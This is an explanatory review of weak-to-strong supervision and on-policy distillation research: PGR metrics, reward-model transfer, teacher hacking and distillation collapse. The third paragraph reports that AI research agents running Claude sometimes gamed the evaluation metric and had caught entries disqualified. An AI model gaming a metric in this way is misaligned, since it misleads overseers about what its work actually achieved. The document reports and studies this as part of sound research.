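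Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, such as training only on the teacher's most confident labels. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000 of computing, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents shared findings and code, but each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR.

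The people's task was to tune existing methods, while the agents started with implementations of those methods and were free to invent others. Many of the inventions relied heavily on information already in the student. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that favored the same answer regardless of the order of the two answers. It gave more weight to teacher labels that agreed with this pattern. It then adjusted the student, without labels, to make its choices more confident and less dependent on order, and averaged 16 students trained this way. A high PGR therefore shows that developers can get good preferences out of the student without many correct labels, but not that the teacher's labels contained most of the information.

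The agents could also have their predictions scored as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which helps choose a method as well as measure it, so 0.97 is probably too high. The agents also sometimes gamed the metric, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

Tests on new tasks are better evidence. The team applied the two best methods to judging math solutions and computer code, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math. On code, its PGR was 0.47, about twice the human result. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on math but reduced performance on code, where the student's judgments were much weaker.

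A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The tested method estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the label with the stronger model's own preference. On the production data, Sonnet's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The team suspects it asked for them in the wrong way, since it only had the model answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

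### How a PGR can reach 1,537.5 percent

A reward model also has to work on prompts and answers unlike those in its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.2 1B teaching Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B teaching Qwen3 8B. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each teacher and student on one dataset, then tested them on that dataset and on the other two of the same type.

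The team reports three measures besides PGR, all in percentage points. Weak-to-strong raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the training dataset's own test. Absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset. The net transfer score starts from that second difference and subtracts any accuracy that the student lost, relative to its teacher, on the training dataset. These are the Llama results with HelpSteer3 as the training dataset:

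| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | PGR on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 | 0 |
| Student, plain training | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 | 0.32 |
| Student, SEAM | 58.36 | 62.91 | 70.14 | −2.95 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 | 0.67 |
| Strong ceiling | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 | 1 |

In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer and the weak model uses them to choose a label. The resulting student beat the teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 points on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score was −5.72.

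ANCHOR is the team's own method. It keeps a frozen copy of the original strong model and penalizes the student if its internal representations of an answer move too far from the copy's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak labels}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}.$$

The second term is the average squared difference between the two models' last-layer representations, and λ is 0.0001. This term is meant to stop the student from replacing generally useful knowledge with patterns that work only on the training dataset. Making λ 100 times larger kept the student closer to the original model but made it less accurate.

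ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on the three new measures. It also chose the best of four answers an average of 2.2 percentage points more often than plain training did. But it didn't always help. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

Some of the study's PGR values are enormous. The accuracies in its appendix show where two of them come from, both with Qwen models tested on their training dataset:

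| | PKU-SafeRLHF, confidence loss | Anthropic Helpful, SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 87.97 | 71.05 |
| Student | 89.20 | 67.63 |
| Strong ceiling | 88.05 | 71.31 |
| Student minus teacher | 1.23 | −3.42 |
| Ceiling minus teacher | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| PGR | 1,537.5% | −1,315.4% |

The first student was about one point better than its teacher and the second was about three points worse. Dividing these unremarkable differences by a tiny gap makes them look extreme. The PKU-SafeRLHF test has 1,222 pairs, so the 0.08 points between teacher and ceiling are a single pair. If the ceiling model had judged two fewer pairs correctly, the first student would have had a PGR of about −1,500 percent. Accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.8 points for these models, so these results can't show whether the ceiling was really above the teacher.

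The highest PGR in the study, 4,200 percent, belongs to a SEAM student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. On Anthropic Harmless, that student was right 55.1 percent of the time, compared with 63.6 percent for its teacher. Le and colleagues note that PGR is unreliable when the gap is small and report it mainly for comparison with earlier studies. The Qwen teacher was also hardly weak on these datasets. It had less than a quarter of the student's parameters but predicted preferences almost as well as the student could with correct labels.

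Weak labels weren't the main obstacle to transfer either. On new datasets, plainly trained students were on average 6.37 points less accurate than a strong model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. Most of that gap, 5.22 points, remained when students were trained on correct labels from their original dataset. Weak labels added the other 1.15 points, which ANCHOR reduced to 0.23.

The teacher can also face unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones for a stronger student model. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

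### Learning from the difference between two weak models

In all these experiments, the weak model labels answers. But in Geng and colleagues' delta learning experiments, described in the previous section, two weak models write the answers, and the student learns to prefer the better model's answers. PGR can't be computed for their main result because nobody trained the student on ground truth. Training on GPT-4o's labels can't serve as the ceiling because it gave a slightly lower score than training on the weak models' answers.

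The improvement depends on the contrast between the answers. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred answers that remained lowered its average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO to train it to prefer those same answers over worse ones raised the average to 64.5. In another experiment, training the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

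The team explains this with a proof for logistic regression, in which a classifier is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let α be the cosine of that angle. A teacher with α = 0.3 is right about 60 percent of the time, and one with α = 0.1 about 53 percent. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger one's leaves a component of 0.2 in the correct direction, plus the difference between their errors. Pushing the student that way improves it if

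$$(\alpha_{\text{better}}-\alpha_{\text{worse}})(1-\alpha_{\text{student}}^2) \;>\; \alpha_{\text{student}}\,s,$$

where s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so s is usually close to zero. Training also has to stop before the teachers' errors build up.

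The left side shrinks as the student improves. With these two teachers, it falls from 0.15 for a student that is right 67 percent of the time to 0.02 for one that is right 90 percent of the time. Very weak teachers may therefore do little to improve an excellent student, even when one teacher is clearly better than the other.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models of different sizes, the student's gain grew with the difference in quality between the paired answers until the preferred answers were about 0.55 points better on a five-point scale, and then leveled off. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the student worse. Both answers in those pairs were much better than the student's own, and training made the student less likely to produce either.

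*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a difference between weak models in another way. It compares a small model before and after preference training and builds answers from tokens that the training made more likely. Stronger models trained on these answers improved more than those trained on the small model's ordinary answers.

### How much a small model resembles a human supervisor

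In the chat experiments, the "correct" labels in the training data mostly came from people. The ceiling is therefore a model trained under ordinary human supervision, and a PGR of 1 means that the student did as well as that model. The experiments don't test whether people could supervise a model on questions they can't judge themselves. For those questions, nobody would have the correct labels needed to train a ceiling model and calculate the PGR. Developers would have to choose a method on easier tasks and hope that it transferred, but the agents' best methods transferred only partly.

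Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, large language models learn from human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. It could then copy a human supervisor's errors much more easily than a small model's. Second, the strong students had probably seen people do similar tasks well in their training text, whereas a more capable future system might have abilities that no text demonstrates. The team found some evidence that a weak teacher can still help without such exposure. An old image classifier taught a stronger vision model that had never seen a classification label during its original training, and the student clearly outperformed its teacher.

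In other ways, the experiments may be too pessimistic. A small model labels each pair once, while people can look things up, break a problem into parts, or ask another AI system to point out flaws. But people may also have to judge material far outside their experience, which Jeon and colleagues compare to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. Their image results suggest that labels on such material could do more harm than good.

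Most of these studies also stop once they have measured the reward model's accuracy. Burns and colleagues didn't use theirs for reinforcement learning, and Le and colleagues used theirs only to choose among four answers. A policy trained against such a reward model would tend to exploit any errors the reward model had kept from its teacher, and PGR doesn't show which errors those are. The OpenAI team also suggested a more realistic version of the experiment, in which third graders would supervise the strongest models.

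## When does moving closer to the teacher make a student worse?

A student can lose accuracy by copying the mistakes of a weak teacher, or even those of a stronger one. Tiapkin and colleagues call it teacher hacking when the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the ground truth as training continues.

Suppose a teacher writes better summaries than its student but sometimes invents a detail. The distances below are total variation.

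| | Full and accurate | Brief and accurate | Invented detail | Distance to teacher | Distance to ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Teacher | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Student at the start | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Student halfway | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Student at the end | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |

Imitating the teacher helps at first because the teacher is closer to the ground truth than the student. In the second half of training, the student mostly learns to invent details, so it ends up better than it began but worse than it was halfway through.

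Comparing a student with its teacher on held-out prompts can reveal overfitting but not teacher hacking. An overfitted student resembles its teacher on the training prompts but not on new ones, whereas a student that is hacking its teacher gets closer to it on both.

### An experiment with a known ground truth

Tiapkin and colleagues used a language model as the ground truth, much as the gold-reward experiments used a reward model. Their oracle was Google's 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, and they defined its distribution over completions as correct. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters. They first trained both teacher and student on the oracle's completions to between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts. They then trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, using 200,000 to 500,000 prompts. The tasks were summarizing news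 articles, translating English into German and following instructions.

Training lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the data. In one version, the student trained in every epoch on the same completions, which the teacher had generated in advance. The student kept getting closer to the teacher on held-out prompts, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. This reversal didn't happen in the first one to three epochs on the fixed completions, or when the teacher or the student generated new completions for every epoch.

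With fixed completions, the training loss fell faster than with fresh ones, but the student ended up further from both the teacher and the oracle. The fresh completions came from the same flawed teacher or from the student imitating it, so the teacher's flaws alone don't explain the damage. Repetition seems to matter too, which suggests that teacher hacking isn't entirely separate from overfitting here.

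The team also tested the variety of prompts by using only a half or a fifth of them, with two or five completions for each, so that the total number of completions stayed constant. The training loss and the distance to the teacher barely changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. A developer who measured only the distance to the teacher would have missed this. Developers with a fixed number of completions should therefore spread them over as many prompts as possible.

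Developers could look for one warning sign of teacher hacking without an oracle. On a plot of distance to the teacher against training time with logarithmic axes, training on fresh completions produced a straight line, while training on fixed completions departed from that line as teacher hacking set in. The experiment measured likeness to the oracle rather than the quality of the text, so it doesn't show how much readers would notice.

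### The teacher as a reward model

Fixed examples have another weakness. A teacher's solutions contain few of the student's mistakes, so they don't show the student how to continue after making one. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a completion and the teacher scores it token by token. The score for a token compares the probabilities that the teacher (T) and the student (S) give it, based on the prompt and everything the student has written so far:

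$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is 1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.02, the score is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. Averaged over the tokens the student might write next, the score is the negative reverse KL divergence from the teacher at that point in the text. The teacher thus acts as a reward model. Developers need access to its probabilities, but unlike in adversarial distillation, they don't have to train a separate reward model.

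In imitation learning, a learner that copies an expert's examples with a small error rate ε can accumulate losses in proportion to εT² over T steps, because each error leads to less familiar situations, as Song and Zheng describe. Asking the expert for advice in the situations the learner reaches can slow this growth, but only if the expert knows how to recover from the learner's errors.

### When wrong answers get higher scores

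A language model's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, and that text may be wrong. Suppose a student writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and then starts to add 6. The teacher may give "60" a high probability because it is the most natural continuation, even though the teacher would have computed 62 itself.

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared students' right and wrong solutions to the same problems. They added up the scores over each solution and counted how often the wrong one had the higher total. With random scores, this would happen 50 percent of the time. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student.

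| Teacher | Math (two sets) | CommonsenseQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 36–39% | 37% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36–39% | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35–38% | 32% | 50% | 66% |

On SuperGPQA, a test of specialized knowledge, the scores were worse than random, and the largest teacher's were the worst. Gemma 3 teachers did better, favoring the wrong solution 22 to 39 percent of the time. Adding up scores also makes them depend on length.

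Averaging over tokens removes that effect, but the scores still aren't very informative. *DiffGate* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter teacher disagreed with its student almost equally on correct and incorrect math solutions. On programming problems, the average disagreement was 0.55 nats per token for incorrect programs and 0.48 for correct ones. A randomly chosen incorrect program would show more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct one only about 60 percent of the time.

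Much of the disagreement between student and teacher concerns wording. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, sorted the tokens in 8,192 math solutions into categories. Disagreement averaged 1.23 nats on style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, and 0.35 nats on mathematical content, such as numbers and operators. A student may therefore receive stronger corrections for how it phrases a step than for getting the step wrong.

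The teacher may also become less useful as the student's text gets longer. In *Knowing When to Teach* (2026), a teacher took over solutions that the student had partly written. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, even though the teacher's probabilities for the student's text moved closer to the student's own. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) similarly reports that when the student's text already contained an error, training with on-policy distillation reduced the KL divergence from the teacher, but accuracy didn't improve and often fell.

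### A gain and a collapse

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful training run with one that went badly wrong. In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a math model that other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the model used as the student. In the other run, the teacher was Qwen3 4B and the student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had only been pretrained. The table gives results on AIME math problems from 2024 to 2026.

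| | Accuracy | Answers that hit the length limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The first student gained 16.2 points. The second gained 5.2 points, closing 27 percent of the gap to its teacher, but almost stopped finishing its answers. Its accuracy alone would suggest modest progress.

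The loss fell smoothly in both runs, and the second student learned its teacher's preferences very well, so the collapse wasn't a failure of optimization. Cui and colleagues took answers that each student had written before training and compared the top and bottom 10% by teacher score. Training made the high-scoring answers more likely relative to the low-scoring ones in both runs, but the shift in log-probability was 0.07 in the successful run and about 26 in the collapsed one.

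A teacher that writes good answers can still be a poor judge of its student's answers, and this problem was visible before training began. The JustRL teacher gave higher scores to the student's correct and shorter answers. Qwen3 4B gave its highest scores to long, repetitive answers that were almost never correct, although it rarely writes such answers itself. One likely reason is that after several repetitions, another is easy to predict, even for a model that rarely starts repeating on its own.

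Teachers of the same size can have very different effects on a student. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student reached 44 to 46 percent accuracy when taught by a version of Qwen3 4B trained by reinforcement learning on math, but only 23 to 25 percent when taught by Qwen3 4B itself. Another student learned more from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher than from a 7-billion-parameter one.

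Cui and colleagues largely reversed the collapse by ignoring every answer that hit the length limit. Average accuracy on four math tests rose from 10.2 to 13.2 percent, even though only about a tenth of the sampled answers still affected training. Fine-tuning the student before distillation avoided the collapse and raised accuracy to 16.4 percent, partly because the student started stronger.

### Copying a choice that the student can't carry out

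The teacher's advice can also be right for the teacher and wrong for the student. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, constructed an example in which a problem has two possible routes to a solution:

| | Teacher chooses it | Teacher then succeeds | Student chooses it | Student then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 80% | 95% | 20% | 10% |
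| Route 2 | 20% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The teacher succeeds 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 94 percent of the time, and the student succeeds 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 66 percent of the time. If the student copies the teacher's choice of route but gets no better at finishing either one, its success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 24 percent.

Meanwhile, the KL divergence between the two models' choices falls from 0.83 nats to zero. Halfway through, when the student picks each route equally often, the divergence is 0.22 nats and the success rate is 45 percent. Judged by the divergence, the student seems to improve steadily even though it is getting worse.

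Xu and colleagues also proved when this happens. Let ε be how far the student's choice has moved toward the teacher's, from 0 to 1. Let D be the reverse KL divergence, F the student's success rate, and Q the student's chance of success after making a given choice. At the start,

$$\frac{dD}{d\varepsilon} = -\mathrm{Var}(A), \qquad \frac{dF}{d\varepsilon} = \mathrm{Cov}(A,\,Q).$$

Moving the student closer to the teacher reduces the divergence whenever the two models disagree, but it raises the success rate only if the student can usually carry out the choices that the teacher makes more often than the student does.

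The example is deliberately artificial and shows only that such harm is possible. In real training, the student also practices the later steps, so it may eventually learn to finish route 1. If it learned everything the teacher does, it would succeed 94 percent of the time. The danger is greatest when the student is too small, or training too short, to learn the whole route. This may help explain a pretraining result that Song and Zheng describe. For a student with a fixed size and training budget, better teachers helped up to a point, after which even better ones made the student worse.

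### Checking the teacher's advice against results

One remedy is to reward the student for correct answers as well as for following the teacher. Another is to follow the teacher only where its advice fits the outcome. If the student's answer was correct, advice to make one of its tokens less likely is suspect. If the answer was wrong, so is advice to make one of its tokens more likely. Xu and colleagues compared these remedies on seven math tests, using a 4-billion-parameter teacher:

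| Training method | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation alone | 42.7% | 48.4% |
| With an added reward for correct answers | 43.8% | 49.6% |
| Ignoring advice that conflicts with the outcome | 45.0% | 49.8% |
| Giving such advice less weight | 46.2% | 50.8% |
| Teacher | 46.4% | 46.4% |

The last method, which Xu and colleagues developed, multiplies each score A by

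$$g_t = \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{z A_t}{\nu}\right),$$

where z is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ν is the median size of the scores in that answer. The scores are then rescaled so that their total size stays the same. With β at 0.001, the method hardly affects a typical token. A token with 1,000 times the median disagreement gets a weight of 0.73 if the teacher's advice fits the outcome and 0.27 if it doesn't. A few such extreme tokens seem to matter a great deal, because the share of the total score that conflicted with outcomes fell from 53 to 28 percent.

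Better use of outcomes may not explain the whole improvement. When the team randomly shuffled the outcomes among answers, average accuracy on three of the tests was 44.1 percent, compared with 45.8 for the full method and 42.6 for on-policy distillation alone. Almost half of the gain therefore remained, though the shuffled result comes from a single training run.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher is more useful on the student's failures or its successes. DiffGate uses the teacher only on failed attempts, since those need correcting. *Correcting or Continuing?* suggests that on-policy distillation works best when the student's text is mostly right and can fail when training concentrates on problems where the student makes mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, reweighting only the scores for correct answers did 1.2 points worse than reweighting all of them, and reweighting only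 the scores for wrong answers did 2.2 points worse. Reweighting seems to help on both kinds of attempt, and somewhat more on correct ones.

### Starting from the teacher

Developers can also treat the teacher as a starting point. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, use the standard RLHF objective but put the teacher in the place of the reference policy. The best policy is then the teacher's distribution reweighted by the reward:

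$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_T(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This policy's average reward can't be lower than the teacher's. An exact copy of the teacher would have no KL penalty and the same average reward as the teacher. The best policy's average reward minus its penalty must be at least that high.

The guarantee applies only if the reward is a good measure of quality, and Yu and colleagues don't have such a reward. Their teacher is the same model as the student, with extra information such as a worked solution in its prompt, and training always treats the teacher's answer as better than the student's. The label is wrong when the student's answer is better, as in the earlier methods that labeled answers by who wrote them. Reweighting also can't introduce an answer that the teacher would never write.

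### How a student surpasses its teacher

Suppose the teacher writes a flawed answer 20 percent of the time, a good one 75 percent and an excellent one 5 percent, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. With β at 0.25, the reweighted student writes the excellent answer about six times as often as the teacher. The table also includes a careless student that has learned to reproduce the teacher's flawed answers.

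| | Flawed | Good | Excellent | Average reward | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.425 | 0 |
| Reweighted student | 2.4% | 65.4% | 32.2% | 0.649 | 0.46 |
| Careless student | 63% | 37% | 0% | 0.185 | 0.46 |

The two students are equally far from the teacher, but the reweighted student is much better than the teacher and the other is much worse. An exact copy would be only as good as the teacher, so a student must differ from its teacher to surpass it. Moving the reweighted student closer to the teacher would lower its average reward.

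A student can surpass its teacher without any reward for correct answers. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-parameter student trained only with on-policy distillation scored 48.4 percent against the teacher's 46.4, although this was a single run. Fang and colleagues' method also uses no such reward. It compares the student with its own pretrained version to find which tokens later training has made more or less likely, then strengthens those changes wherever the teacher's score points in the same direction.

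With this method, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1 percent on six math tests, compared with 73.8 for its 30-billion-parameter teacher and 65.7 for a student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation. Its scores ranged from nine points above the teacher's on AIME 2025 to five below on AIME 2026, so it might not lead on other tests. The teacher was still essential, since removing the check against it in a test with a smaller student reduced accuracy to zero and shortened every answer to 13 tokens or fewer.

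Some methods deliberately push the student past the teacher. Song and Zheng describe one that measures how the teacher differs from a reference model and trains the student to exaggerate that difference. If the reference uses a good method 20 percent of the time and the teacher uses it 50 percent, doubling the difference in log-odds would raise the student's share to 80 percent. The same process can also amplify the teacher's flaws. In Fang and colleagues' tests, this kind of extrapolation beat ordinary on-policy distillation with both Qwen teachers but scored 6.3 points lower than it with a teacher from Xiaomi's MiMo family.

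A student can become more accurate on average without becoming able to solve harder problems. Cui and colleagues gave their untrained student up to 1,024 attempts at AIME problems, and it solved 73 of them at least once. After successful on-policy distillation, students solved 65 or 63 of those problems with fewer attempts. Distillation made correct answers more frequent, but the team found no problem that only a trained student could solve.

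Once a student is nearly as good as its teacher, developers therefore have to measure its accuracy and faults such as unfinished answers, instead of its distance from the teacher. They can also test a teacher before training by using it to score a sample of the student's own answers, then reading the highest-scoring ones. In the collapsed run, those answers were already long, repetitive and almost always wrong.
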